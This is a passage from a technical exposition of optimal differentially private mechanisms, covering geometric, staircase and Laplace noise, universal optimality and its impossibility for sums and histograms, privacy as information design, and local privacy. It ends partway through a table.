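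The optimal mechanisms pass this test. Transferring probability between outputs also works for the worst-case objective, because it cannot raise the loss at any count. Gupte and Sundararajan break ties among the optimal mechanisms by choosing one with the smallest total distance, which has the same pattern of falling and rising outputs as before.

Suppose that some output r of this mechanism fails the test, so that x₁ + x₃ > (α + 1/α)·x₂. Privacy limits x₃ to at most x₂/α, so x₁ is greater than α·x₂. Output r therefore does not rise fully at the first step, so every lower output falls fully there. By the same reasoning, r does not fall fully at the second step, so every higher output rises fully there. With the privacy constraints on the other step, this means x₁ + x₃ is at least (α + 1/α)·x₂ for every output, and strictly greater for r. Summing over all outputs gives 2 > α + 1/α, which is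 false for every α below 1.

This argument also proves the theorem for users with priors, without counting constraints. The test also shows that a count with more geometric noise can always be produced from one with less. An agency can therefore give officials a count at ε = 1 and then randomise that count further to get a public version at ε = 0.1. If the two groups combine their counts, they learn nothing about the data beyond what the officials already had. With independent noise for each version, the combined guarantee would weaken to ε = 1.1.

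Neither theorem covers the weaker guarantee that allows a small δ. *Differentially Private Consistent Release of Counting Queries* (2026) studies this guarantee for one objective, worst-case error, and uses the binding privacy constraints to characterise all the optimal mechanisms.

### Why sums and histograms have no such mechanism

For any statistic with finitely many values, each user has a best oblivious mechanism, because the linear program always has a solution. Universal optimality is a much stronger condition, requiring one mechanism from which every user can recover their own optimum. A single mechanism is useful because the privacy losses of separate mechanisms for each user would add up, and because the publisher of a public report does not know who will read it.

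Hai Brenner and Kobbi Nissim showed in *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms* that this stronger property almost never holds beyond a single count. It fails for sums of values that can exceed 1, histograms with three or more categories, and two or more counts published together, whether users have priors or guard against the worst case.

Their smallest example has one person whose value is 0, 1 or 2. Any value can change directly into any other, so the graph of neighbouring answers is a triangle. For a count from 0 to 2, the graph is a path because 0 and 2 are not neighbours.

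Suppose two users want to name the true value, with ε = 1. The first thinks all three values are equally likely. Her only optimal mechanism returns the true value with probability 1/(1 + 2α) ≈ 0.576 and each of the others with probability 0.212. The second knows that the value is 0 or 1 and thinks these are equally likely. His optimal mechanisms never return 2, and they return the true value with probability 1/(1 + α) ≈ 0.731 if it is 0 or 1.

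Assume that both users could recover their optimal mechanisms from a single private mechanism U. The second user's guess of 0 is exactly e times as likely under value 0 as under value 1, which is the largest ratio that privacy allows. Every output of U that leads him to guess 0 must therefore have that ratio too, because an average reaches a maximum only if all its parts do. Likewise, every output that leads him to guess 1 must have the ratio 1/e. Since he always guesses 0 or 1, each output of U is either e times as likely under 0 as under 1, or the reverse.

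The first user sometimes guesses 2. Her optimal mechanism makes that guess e times as likely under value 2 as under either value 0 or value 1. By the same reasoning, any output of U that leads her to guess 2 must have the same two ratios, so it is equally likely under 0 and 1. This is a contradiction, because no output of U can be equally likely under both.

The conflict does not arise on the path. There, an output that points to 2 is e times as likely when the true answer is 1 as when it is 0, so the second user can treat it as evidence for 1. On the triangle, such an output does not help him at all.

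In this example, using one user's mechanism for both makes the other user moderately less accurate. If the publisher uses the first user's mechanism, the second is right 68.2% of the time instead of 73.1%. If the publisher uses the second user's mechanism, the first is right 48.7% of the time instead of 57.6%.

Triangles are common. For example, an agency might publish the number of smokers and the number of diabetics. One person may be neither, only a smoker or only a diabetic, and a single change to that person's record can turn any of these cases into any other. Giving the common mechanism the whole dataset does not help, because three datasets that differ only in that person's record form the same triangle.

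Brenner and Nissim extend the argument to any graph that contains a cycle, again for users who want the exact answer. In a cycle with an even number of answers, an output that points to one answer is least likely when the true answer is the one directly opposite, and more likely when the true answer is on either side of that opposite answer. A user who considers only the opposite answer and its two neighbors possible has no use for such an output.

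A graph without cycles also has no universally optimal mechanism if some answer has k ≥ 3 neighbours and ε is below ln(k − 1). The only candidate would have to return that answer with negative probability. The star of reviewers' proposals needed a negative base weight below the same threshold, for the same reason. When ε is below ln 2, about 0.69, only statistics whose answers form a path, as counts do, can have a universally optimal mechanism.

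The impossibility depends on which users the mechanism must serve. On the triangle, randomised response applied to the single bit "is the value 0?" is optimal for every user who cares only about that bit. Fernandes, McIver and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Optimality and Robust Utility Bounds for Metric Differential Privacy*, prove that every finite graph of answers has universally optimal mechanisms for some non-trivial losses, even when the privacy requirement depends on other distances. They also extend the negative result from users who want the exact answer to a wide class of other losses. For sums, they trace the failure to users whose loss strictly increases with distance. Because universally optimal mechanisms are rare, they propose comparing a mechanism with the most information that any mechanism with the same privacy guarantee could convey. This limit always exists, and a convex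 optimisation algorithm can compute it.

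## Publishing statistics for people who must act on them

Most statistics have no universally optimal mechanism, so a publisher usually has to decide whom to serve. In Schmutte and Yoder's model, the publisher designs the mechanism for someone who will use the output to make a decision, such as a school district choosing how many places to create.

The user cares about one statistic ω of the dataset, such as a count or a sum, and receives a payoff u(a, ω) from action a. The publisher and the user share a prior p(d) over datasets. Events then happen in this order:

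1. The publisher commits to an ε-differentially private mechanism M and announces it.
2. The mechanism draws an output r from M(· | d).
3. The user updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

The publisher wants to maximise the user's expected payoff. This is the privacy design problem, taking into account how the user remaps the output. Economists call such problems information design, because the designer can influence the user's action only through what the user learns.

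### Privacy as a limit on beliefs

Let b_r(d) be the probability that the user gives to dataset d after seeing output r, and let m(r) be the overall probability of r. By Bayes' rule,

b_r(d)/p(d) = M(r | d)/m(r).

For a given output, the left side is therefore proportional to M(r | d), and the privacy constraint for neighbours d and d′ becomes

b_r(d)/p(d) ≤ exp(ε)·b_r(d′)/p(d′).

Each of these inequalities is linear in the belief, so together they define a convex polyhedron of permitted beliefs around the prior. No output of a private mechanism can move the user's belief outside this polyhedron. For example, if the user initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a person is ill, then at ε = 1 the user's belief after seeing the output must lie between 3.9% and 23.2%.

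The converse also holds. If the publisher picks permitted beliefs b_r and weights m(r) so that the weighted average of the beliefs is the prior p, then M(r | d) = m(r)·b_r(d)/p(d) defines a private mechanism that produces exactly those beliefs. The publisher can therefore choose the beliefs directly, instead of the probabilities M(r | d).

The limit applies to beliefs about the whole dataset, and what it implies for one person depends on the observer's prior. In *Online Appendix for “Information Design for Differential Privacy”*, Schmutte and Yoder (2025) prove that if an observer thinks people's records are independent, the output changes the odds that a given person has a trait by a factor of at most exp(ε). With correlated records, the odds can change more. If a husband and wife always fall ill together, the output can change the odds that he is ill by a factor of exp(2ε), because the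 observer is comparing datasets that differ in two records.

### Why the corners are enough

Write V(b) for the expected payoff from the best action under belief b:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(d)·u(a, ω(d)), summed over all d.

Each action's expected payoff is linear in the belief b, so the payoff from the best action, a maximum of linear functions, is convex in b. If an output leads to a belief that is not a corner of the polyhedron, that belief is an average of corners, and the publisher can split the output into several that each lead to one corner. By convexity, the split does not lower the expected payoff, which makes sense because the user could always ignore the extra detail. Some optimal mechanism therefore uses only corners, and it never needs more outputs than there are datasets.

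Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier*, describe the corners exactly. Each corner assigns a whole-number level ℓ(d) to every dataset, such that neighbours' levels differ by at most 1, and the belief is proportional to

p(d)·exp(ε·ℓ(d)).

The pairs of neighbours whose levels differ by exactly 1 must also connect all the datasets. Otherwise, one could slightly raise or lower the levels of a whole group of datasets without breaking a constraint, and the belief would not be a corner. With n people there are at most n + 1 levels. For two people with one bit each, there are six corners. Four each favour a single dataset, one favours the datasets in which the two bits match, and one favours those in which they differ.

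Substituting a corner into the formula for M gives

M(r | d) = μ(r)·exp(ε·ℓ_r(d)),

where μ(r) is m(r) divided by the sum of p(d)·exp(ε·ℓ_r(d)) over all datasets. This is an exponential mechanism with η = ε, a whole-number score of sensitivity 1, and a normaliser that always equals 1. So every problem in this model has an exponential mechanism among its solutions. This is a stronger result than the folklore claim that every private mechanism is an exponential mechanism, because the score can take only a limited set of forms and the factor of 2 in the privacy bound disappears.

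The designer still has to find the right levels, which usually differ from the user's payoffs. For instance, a payoff of minus the squared error changes by different amounts between successive counts, while the levels at a corner can change only by 1 or 0. The number of corners also grows rapidly with the size of the data, and Xu and Zhao leave open how to find the best corners for a given decision.

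### Counts when people are interchangeable

For an oblivious mechanism, the permitted beliefs about the statistic form their own polyhedron, with one pair of constraints for each pair of neighbouring values. A mechanism that uses the whole dataset can lead to any belief about the statistic that results from a permitted belief about the dataset. Oblivious mechanisms are good enough for every user exactly when these two sets of beliefs are the same.

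For counts they are the same if the prior does not change when people swap places. The proof averages M(r | d) over all datasets with the same count, which keeps the mechanism private, as in the worst-case version of the result. A symmetric prior makes those datasets equally likely, so the user learns exactly as much about the count as before.

People's records may be correlated, as long as the correlation is the same for everyone. The appendix gives a counterexample for unequal correlation, similar to the earlier one with Anna, Boris and Clara. Of three colleagues tested for Covid, two are married to each other and almost always have the same result, so a mechanism that uses the names can distinguish a count of 1 from a count of 2 much better than an oblivious one.

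Schmutte and Yoder show that if people are interchangeable, the publisher can ignore who has which record even when records can take more than two values, so the mechanism needs only the number of people with each value. For 40 households with zero, one or two young children each, this reduces 3^40 possible datasets to 861 possible sets of counts.

### Why sums are different

When each record is a magnitude, such as an income or a number of children, the records contain useful information beyond their sum. For every prior and every ε, some user would do better with a mechanism that uses this information than with an oblivious mechanism, which uses only the sum.

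An example with two people, each with a record of 0, 1 or 2, shows why. Changing one record can turn a sum of 0 into a sum of 2, so under an oblivious mechanism with ε = 1, no output can be more than e times as likely under one sum as under the other. But three datasets have a sum of 2: (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are one change away from (0, 0), and (1, 1), which is two changes away. A mechanism that uses the whole dataset can produce an output that is e times as likely under (0, 2) or (2, 0) as under (0, 0), and e² times as likely under (1, 1). If all nine possible datasets are equally likely, this output is on average (e² + 2e)/3 ≈ 4.28 times as likely under a sum of 2 as under a sum of 0.

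This stronger evidence must be valuable for some decision. Suppose the user can take a bet that wins 1 if the sum is 2, loses 10 if it is 0, and otherwise pays nothing. He should bet only if a sum of 2 is more than 10 times as likely as a sum of 0. The prior odds are 3:1, and an oblivious mechanism can raise them to 8.2:1 at most, so he never bets. The other mechanism can raise them to 12.8:1, which makes the bet worth taking. The general proof works the same way. If a mechanism can produce a belief about the sum that lies outside the oblivious polyhedron, a plane separates that belief from the polyhedron. The plane describes a choice between two actions for which only the new belief is useful.

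### The school district

In a 2025 draft of their paper, Schmutte and Yoder apply this to a district that must decide how many pre-kindergarten places to create. The district's loss is the squared difference between the number of places and the number of children under 4, and it relies on a count that the Census Bureau publishes with ε = 1. The example has 40 households, whose records are independent. Based on survey data for Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, each household has no young children with probability 0.89, one with probability 0.09 and two with probability 0.02.

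If the Bureau published nothing, the district would plan for about 5 children, and its expected squared error would be a little over 6.

| What the Bureau publishes | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Number of children plus geometric noise | 3.37 |
| Number of children plus the best independent noise | 3.27 |
| Output of a mechanism designed to use the whole dataset | 2.48 |

All three figures assume the district makes the best use of the output. Changing the shape of the noise reduces the error by only 3%, while using the whole dataset reduces it by 26%.

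A simple mechanism gets most of this gain. The Bureau adds geometric noise to the number of households with young children and publishes the result. One household can change that number by only 1, but it can change the number of children by 2, so at ε = 1 the noise has a variance of 1.84 instead of 7.84. On average, 0.8 of the 40 households have a second young child, so the district adds 1 to the published number to estimate the number of children. Its error then comes from the noise and from the difference between 1 and the actual number of two-child households. The expected square of that difference is 40 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.2² ≈ 0.82, so the expected squared error is 1.84 + 0.82 ≈ 2.7.

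This mechanism does well because few households have two young children. If zero, one and two young children were equally likely, publishing the noisy number of children would be better. With the best linear correction for each, its error would be 6.1, compared with 10.1 for the noisy number of households. The best way to publish a sum therefore depends on the prior in a way that the best way to publish a count often does not.

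### When higher beliefs call for higher actions

The district also has to buy school buses, and the number it needs depends on how many households have young children. Because this is a count, an oblivious mechanism is enough if households are interchangeable. Schmutte and Yoder prove that the geometric mechanism is the best choice whenever believing the count is higher calls for a higher action, such as buying more buses.

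The 2025 draft by Schmutte and Yoder proves this for supermodular payoffs, for which the gain from moving to a higher action never falls as the count rises. In their example the district wants to keep down both the number of households per bus and its spending on buses, so with a buses and ω households its payoff is

u(a, ω) = −ω/a − c·a,

where c is the cost of a bus. More households make an extra bus more valuable, so the payoff is supermodular.

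The theorem for distance-based losses does not cover this problem, because such a loss never falls as the error grows. Suppose c = 1 and there are 100 households. The best choice is 10 buses, at a total cost of 20. Planning for 64 households would mean 8 buses and a total cost of 20.5, while planning for 144 would mean 12 buses and a total cost of 20.33. The total cost is therefore lower when the planner assumes 44 households too many than when the planner assumes 36 too few.

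The corners of the polyhedron help explain the result. At each corner, the level goes up or down by 1 at every step along the path of counts from 0 to n, so there are 2^n corners. The geometric mechanism uses the n + 1 corners whose levels rise to a single peak and then fall. Each of its outputs therefore concentrates the user's belief around one count as sharply as privacy allows. For a supermodular payoff, an action falls further short of the best available payoff as the true count moves away from the range where that action is best, so concentrated beliefs prevent the worst mistakes.

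Schmutte and Yoder rank mechanisms by how strongly their outputs concentrate beliefs around a peak relative to the prior. They prove that a mechanism higher in this ranking is better for every supermodular payoff, and that the geometric mechanism ranks above every other private oblivious mechanism. They needed a new ranking because the classic one, due to the statistician David Blackwell, requires one mechanism to be at least as good as another for every decision, and the geometric mechanism does not meet that requirement.

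The earlier proof for distance-based losses also works in this setting. It moved probability between two outputs a < b, and required only a cut-off such that a is at least as good for counts up to the cut-off and b is at least as good above it. For a distance-based loss, the cut-off is the midpoint between a and b. For a choice between 8 and 12 buses, it is 96 households. Supermodular payoffs always have such cut-offs, so the same transfers work, and the test on three successive counts shows that the geometric mechanism can reproduce the resulting mechanism.

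### A user who asks whether the count is 1

Suppose the count is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, ε = 1, and the user must say whether the count is 1. His answer changes from no to yes as his belief moves from 0 towards 1, then back to no as it moves towards 2. The theorem does not apply because a higher belief does not always make a higher action better.

With three counts the polyhedron of beliefs is a quadrilateral. Its four corners are:

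| Levels for counts 0, 1 and 2 | Belief in 0 | Belief in 1 | Belief in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |

The first three are the beliefs that result from seeing the outputs 0, 1 and 2 of the truncated geometric mechanism. The fourth has a valley instead of a peak, and the geometric mechanism never produces it.

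The beliefs must average to the prior, so there are only two basic ways to combine the corners. One uses the first three and gives the geometric mechanism. The other uses the second and fourth and gives randomised response to the question "is the count 1?". Any other mechanism that uses only corners is a random mixture of these two, so for each user with this prior, one of the two is optimal. Schmutte and Yoder use the same pair as an illustration.

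With the geometric mechanism, the user does best to say yes after output 1 and no otherwise. If the count is 1, he is right with probability 0.462. If it is 0 or 2, he is right with probability 1 − 0.170 = 0.830. His overall chance of being right is

(0.462 + 0.830 + 0.830)/3 ≈ 0.707.

Randomised response is better for this user because it gives the correct answer with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731 whatever the count. Always saying "no" would be right two thirds of the time. The geometric output also helps distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 2, which he doesn't need, and it leaves him less sure whether the count is 1. After an output of 0 or 2, he still gives a count of 1 a probability of 24.5%, compared with 15.5% after randomised response returns "no".

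At ε = 2, the two mechanisms are right 85.2% and 88.1% of the time. If ε is below ln 2 (about 0.69), no output from either mechanism would lead him to say yes, and he does best to ignore the output.

The winner is also an exponential mechanism. Its outputs are yes and no, with equal base weights. The score is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. One person's record can change the correct answer, so the sensitivity is 1. The normaliser is e + 1 for every count, which allows η = ε = 1. The score here equals the user's payoff, but the calibration matters just as much, because the textbook choice, η = 1/2, would be right only 62.2% of the time, worse than always outputting no.

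For a user who wants to name the count, the ranking reverses. He is right 64.1% of the time with the geometric mechanism and 48.7% with randomised response. No private mechanism can give both users their best result. A corner is not an average of other permitted beliefs, so any mechanism that let the first user recover his optimal answers would have to produce only the second and fourth beliefs in the table. The user who wants the count would then be right only 48.7% of the time.

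A publisher who serves both can maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs. The sum is convex because each payoff is, so the publisher still needs to check only the corners and is again choosing between the same two mechanisms. Randomised response is better only if the publisher gives the yes-or-no question at least about 6.5 times as much weight as naming the count.

### Commitment, shared beliefs and a single statistic

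The privacy guarantee already requires the Bureau to commit to a mechanism, and this commitment also makes the output usable. The district can add 1 to the published number only if it knows that the Bureau counted households, and it can weigh that number against its prior only if it knows how much noise the Bureau added. The Bureau can announce the mechanism without weakening privacy, because the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the mechanism.

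The assumption of a common prior is more restrictive. Suppose the publisher believes that a person is healthy with probability 90%, while the user believes 60%. Under randomised response with ε = 1, the user would follow whatever answer he saw, and the publisher would expect him to be right 73.1% of the time. If the publisher released nothing, the user would say "healthy", and the publisher would expect him to be right 90% of the time. More information can therefore make a user with a different prior worse off by the publisher's beliefs, so the argument for using only corners fails.

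For a count and a user whose actions rise with his beliefs, the geometric mechanism is the best oblivious mechanism whatever the user's prior, so the publisher needs to know the prior only to decide whether an oblivious mechanism is enough. For sums and for questions such as "is the count 1?", the publisher has to know much more about the user.

Publishers also have their own interests. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion*, study a platform that wants to sell an advertising space whether or not the web user who will see it is in the advertiser's target group. The advertiser buys if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the user is in the group, and his prior is just under 47.5%. With no privacy constraint, the platform can design its message so that he buys 95% of the time. If the message must satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.1, it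 cannot raise his belief to 50%, so he never buys.

The polyhedron of permitted beliefs is the same as before, but the platform's payoff is no longer convex in the advertiser's belief, so the best mechanism may not use every corner. At ε = 1, if the platform always moved his belief to one end of the permitted interval, 25.0% or 71.1%, he would buy 49% of the time. The platform sells more if it replaces the higher belief with one of exactly 50%, which it can produce 90% of the time, though the advertiser then learns less.

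The polyhedron depends on the strict form of differential privacy. Under the weaker guarantee, which allows a small δ, an output may reveal a person's record with certainty if that output is rare enough. Whether a belief is permitted then depends on how often it occurs and on what the other outputs reveal, so Pan and colleagues find no fixed region of permitted beliefs. In the advertising example, reducing ε slightly, to 0.095, while allowing δ = 0.01 lets the platform sell a little more than half the time instead of never.

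The model also assumes that the user acts on a single statistic. Sometimes one published statistic serves two decisions well. For example, the noisy number of households is the best basis for buying buses and a good one for planning places. In general, though, separate mechanisms for different statistics use up a shared privacy budget, and a joint design requires searching a much larger set of corners.

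Some users want information that is not itself sensitive but is correlated with sensitive data. For example, a seller may want to know customers' willingness to pay, while the law protects their race and gender. Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, divide this problem into two stages. The publisher first chooses how much to reveal about the protected data and releases the least additional information that can support that choice. It can then release anything else that leaves beliefs about the protected data unchanged. Xu and Zhao prove that every undominated way of publishing has this form.

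## Real-valued answers: Laplace noise and the staircase alternative

Geometric noise is the best private noise for a count. Its counterpart on the real line is Laplace noise, which is also the exponential mechanism for a real number when the score is minus the distance from the true value. Under the standard definition of differential privacy, however, Laplace noise is not the best noise for an average or a total. Geng and Viswanath (2016) derived the best noise in *The Optimal Noise-Adding Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, and its density looks like a staircase.

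### Flat steps and sudden drops

Suppose a publisher wants to release a number f(d) and knows only its sensitivity Δ. She adds random noise, and the user uses the result without adjusting it. The user's loss depends only on the size of the error and never falls as the error grows, as with absolute or squared error. There is no prior, so Geng and Viswanath judge the noise by its expected loss at the worst-case true answer.

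Letting the noise distribution depend on the true answer would not help. The publisher could replace the different distributions with their average over a very long range of answers. This average is still private, and its loss is no higher than the worst-case loss of the original.

Write g for the density of the noise. The mechanism is ε-differentially private if

g(x) ≤ exp(ε)·g(y) whenever |x − y| ≤ Δ.

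Laplace noise does not use all the freedom this condition gives. Between two points Δ/2 apart, its density changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/2), although privacy allows exp(ε). A staircase density uses the full factor at once. It stays flat, drops by a factor of exp(ε), stays flat for a distance of Δ, and drops again. For some γ between 0 and 1, its height is

- a for |x| < γΔ,
- a·exp(−ε) for γΔ ≤ |x| < (1 + γ)Δ,
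- a·exp(−2ε) for (1 + γ)Δ ≤ |x| < (2 + γ)Δ, and so on,

where a makes the total probability 1. Moving x by at most Δ changes |x| by at most Δ, which crosses at most one drop, so the noise is ε-differentially private.

Geng and Viswanath prove that, for a broad class of costs, no noise does better than the best staircase. For absolute error, the best choice is γ = 1/(1 + exp(ε/2)), and the expected error is

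Δ·exp(ε/2)/(exp(ε) − 1),

compared with Δ/ε for Laplace noise. With Δ = 1, the expected errors are:

| ε | Laplace noise | Staircase noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.000 | 9.996 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.083 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.007 | 93% |

When ε is small, the difference is about Δε/24, so a publisher who wants strong privacy loses almost no accuracy by using Laplace noise. When ε is large, the staircase concentrates the noise on a narrow central step. At ε = 5, this step extends 0.076 on either side of the true answer and contains the output 91.8% of the time. With Laplace noise, the output is that close only 31.6% of the time.

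The best γ depends on how the user measures error. For squared error at ε = 5 it is about 0.145, nearly twice the value for absolute error, because squared error gives more weight to rare large errors. The expected squared error is then about 0.030, compared with 0.080 for Laplace noise. To choose γ, the publisher has to know which measure the user has in mind, which she does not need to know for a count.

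### Why some staircase always does at least as well

Laplace noise is itself a mixture of staircases. Take staircase curves with the same central height and different values of γ, and average them. Choose the mixture so that, at each distance t below Δ, the share of curves that have not yet dropped is

(exp(−εt/Δ) − exp(−ε))/(1 − exp(−ε)).

The other curves have dropped once, to exp(−ε) times the central height. The average height is therefore exp(−εt/Δ) times the central height, which is the Laplace curve. Over each further distance of Δ, the staircase curves and the Laplace curve shrink by the same factor, so the average continues to match the Laplace curve.

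A publisher could thus produce Laplace noise by drawing γ at random from a suitable distribution and then drawing staircase noise with that γ. The expected loss of Laplace noise is an average of the expected losses of these staircase distributions, so at least one of them has an expected loss no greater than that of Laplace noise. The same argument applies to any symmetric density that never rises away from the centre and falls by the full factor exp(ε) over every distance Δ.

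*Optimality of Staircase Mechanisms for Vector Queries under Differential Privacy* (Melbourne, Diaz and Asoodeh, 2026) extends the theorem to noise added to several numbers at once. The result holds in any number of dimensions, for any norm (a way of measuring the length of a vector) and for any loss function that never decreases as the norm of the noise grows. It settles a conjecture that Geng, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath made after proving a two-dimensional case.

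The proof first makes the noise symmetric. For each level λ, it replaces the region where the density exceeds λ with a ball of the same volume centered at zero. Privacy requires every point within Δ of the original region to have a density of at least λ·exp(−ε). Among regions of a given volume, a ball grows least when we add every point within a fixed distance, so the new noise still satisfies this requirement. It is also at least as concentrated around zero. A further step makes the density fall as fast as privacy allows, and the mixture argument then leaves only staircase densities.

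In numerical comparisons, Melbourne and colleagues found that the advantage over Laplace noise was larger at high ε and in fewer dimensions. Their theorem covers only added noise that does not depend on the data. A mechanism that uses the whole dataset may do better, as one did for the school district.

### A stepped score

Staircase noise is also an exponential mechanism. Let the base measure be length on the whole real line, set η = ε, and use the score

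q(d, r) = −⌊|r − f(d)|/Δ + 1 − γ⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. This score is minus the number of drops between the true answer and r. Changing one record moves f(d) by at most Δ, so the score changes by at most 1. The normaliser is constant, as it is for Laplace noise, so the privacy guarantee is ε = η.

The exponential form can therefore produce the best noise, but only with a score other than the plain distance score. With Δ = 1, if the score is minus the distance, an answer that is off by 0.3 scores higher than one that is off by 0.9. At ε = 5, the best score for absolute error is the same for both answers, even though the user prefers the closer one, because the optimal score depends on the privacy constraint as well as the user's preferences.

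If the answers are whole numbers and Δ = 1, each step beyond the centre contains exactly one whole number on each side, and staircase noise becomes geometric noise. An earlier version of Geng and Viswanath's paper, *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2012), proposes replacing the exponential with the staircase function in other selection problems, with a general guarantee of 2ε-differential privacy.

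### Many releases from the same data

The staircase theorem applies to a single release. Sarwate and colleagues note that the staircase is no longer optimal when a publisher combines many mechanisms. The total privacy loss then depends mainly on the average loss per release, and the staircase has a high average because it often uses the full factor exp(ε).

Suppose one record changes the answer by Δ = 1. At ε = 1, staircase noise has an expected error of 0.960 and an average privacy loss of 0.440. Laplace noise with the same expected error has a slightly weaker guarantee for one release, ε = 1.04, but a lower average loss of 0.395. Gaussian noise with that error has an average loss of 0.346, but its privacy loss has no upper limit, so it satisfies only weaker forms of differential privacy.

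In the limit of many releases with small sensitivity, Gaussian noise is optimal for squared error. For absolute error, the optimal density comes from the Airy function.

### Requiring privacy to vary smoothly

With staircase noise, a tiny change in the data can sharply change the probability density of a published number. At ε = 5, if changing one record moves the true answer by 0.001, the density at some published numbers changes by a factor of 148 because they are now on the other side of a drop in the staircase. Differential privacy permits this because it applies the same limit to every change of one record, however small.

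In *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015) study a stricter requirement called Lipschitz privacy. As in location privacy, the limit depends on distance, so probabilities may differ by a factor of at most exp(εt) between inputs a distance t apart. For a change of 0.001 at ε = 5, that factor is about 1.005. They intend the requirement for private data that can vary continuously, such as GPS traces and electricity readings.

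Staircase noise cannot satisfy this requirement at any finite ε, because its density jumps. Laplace noise can, and Koufogiannis and colleagues prove that it has the smallest expected squared error of any noise that does not depend on the input. They use linear-programming duality, but there is also a short proof by integration by parts. Let V be the noise and g its density. Lipschitz privacy implies that |g′(v)| ≤ ε·g(v) wherever the derivative exists. If V has a finite expected square, then

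1 = ∫ g(v) dv = −∫ v·g′(v) dv ≤ ε·E|V|,

2·E|V| = −∫ v·|v|·g′(v) dv ≤ ε·E[V²].

So the expected absolute error is at least 1/ε and the expected squared error is at least 2/ε². Laplace noise of scale 1/ε achieves both bounds. Staircase noise can have lower error only because its density has jumps, where the inequality for g′ fails.

*Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (2015) uses this result to design a method for releasing the same sensitive data more accurately as the privacy requirement relaxes over time.

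These results concern added noise whose output the user takes at face value. In *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries*, Fernandes, McIver and Morgan (2021) instead allow users to have priors and remap the output, as in the theorem for counts. In their setting, the true answer lies between 0 and 1, and privacy again depends on the distance between answers. They prove that truncated Laplace noise is optimal for every continuous prior and every loss that grows with distance and has a bounded slope, such as absolute or squared error.

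The truncated mechanism is an exponential mechanism with minus the distance as its score, η = ε and a base measure that depends on ε: a density of ε/2 between the ends and a point mass of 1/2 at each end. For a true answer x, the normaliser is

½·exp(−εx) + ½·exp(−ε(1 − x)) + (ε/2)·∫₀¹ exp(−ε|r − x|) dr = 1.

As with a count, the extra weight at the ends keeps the normaliser constant.

The proof divides the interval into N equal steps. Neighbouring grid points are 1/N apart, so their output probabilities may differ by a factor of at most exp(ε/N), and on this grid the truncated geometric mechanism is optimal. Fernandes and colleagues show that the extra loss from using Laplace noise on the grid is at most a constant divided by N. Both this extra loss and the error from treating a continuous answer as a grid point disappear as the grid becomes finer. The proof requires a limit on how steeply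 the loss can change, and they note that Laplace noise is not optimal in general for losses that jump.

The best noise therefore depends on whether small changes in an answer need more protection than large ones. This distinction does not apply to a count, because the smallest possible change is already 1.

### When each person randomises their own record

So far a trusted data holder has collected the true records and randomised only the published result. Under local differential privacy, each person randomises their own record before sending it to the analyst. If the record has k possible values, the mechanism Q must satisfy

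Q(y | x) ≤ exp(ε)·Q(y | x′)

for every output y and every pair of values x and x′. All the values are neighbours, so no pair gets weaker protection because its values are far apart.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, consider a broad class of utilities that are sums over outputs. Each output's contribution scales with its probabilities, and splitting an output into several more informative ones never lowers the total. The class includes mutual information and the usual measures of how well an analyst can distinguish two distributions. For every such utility, some optimal mechanism uses at most k outputs, and each output's probabilities under any two input values are either equal or differ by a factor of exactly exp(ε).

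The reason is the same as for the polyhedron of beliefs: the designer can split any output into corners without lowering the utility. Here the corners are those of a k-dimensional box, because an output's k probabilities, divided by the smallest of them, all lie between 1 and exp(ε). Each corner gives an output of the form

Q(y | x) = μ(y)·exp(ε·ℓ_y(x)),

where ℓ_y(x) is 0 or 1. This is again an exponential mechanism with η = ε and a constant normaliser, but with only two levels, because any two values of a single record are neighbours.

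Amorino and Gloter (2025), in *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms*, prove a related result without assuming a particular utility. They show that every locally private mechanism is equivalent to one with only extreme ratios, followed by further randomisation. They extend this to continuous records, where the box has infinitely many dimensions.

### How many groups to report

The designer still has to choose which values get the higher probability for each output. There are 2^k possible patterns, and Kairouz and colleagues find the best combination with a linear program that has one variable for each. They also identify simple solutions at both ends of the privacy range when the analyst wants to know which of two distributions, P₀ or P₁, the records come from:

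- If ε is small enough, it is best to report one bit, which states whether the person's value is more likely under P₀ or P₁, with randomised response applied to that bit.
- If ε is large enough and the utility is the relative entropy between the two output distributions, it is best to apply randomised response to the full value. The true value then has probability exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + k − 1), and each other value has probability 1/(exp(ε) + k − 1).

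The thresholds for ε depend on P₀ and P₁. Relative entropy is a natural utility here because it determines how fast the probability of one type of error falls as the number of respondents grows, while the other stays below a fixed limit.

Between the thresholds, neither mechanism is necessarily optimal. Kairouz and colleagues tested both on 100 random pairs of distributions over six values. For every pair, the better mechanism achieved at least 70% of the best possible relative entropy. With twelve values, the minimum was 55%.

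*Sort, Partition, Randomize* (Ghazi, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact optimum for every ε. The optimal mechanism sorts the values by the ratio P₀(x)/P₁(x), divides the sorted list into consecutive groups, and applies randomised response to the group's label. Some mechanism of this kind is optimal for every measure of distinguishability in a standard family, which includes relative entropy.

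Suppose a survey question has four answers: never, rarely, often and always. Under P₀ their probabilities are 50%, 25%, 20% and 5%, and under P₁ they are 5%, 20%, 25% and 50%. The relative entropy of P₀ from P₁ is 1.047 without privacy. With privacy, three ways of grouping the answers give:

| ε | Never or rarely / often or always | Never / rarely or often / always | All four separate |
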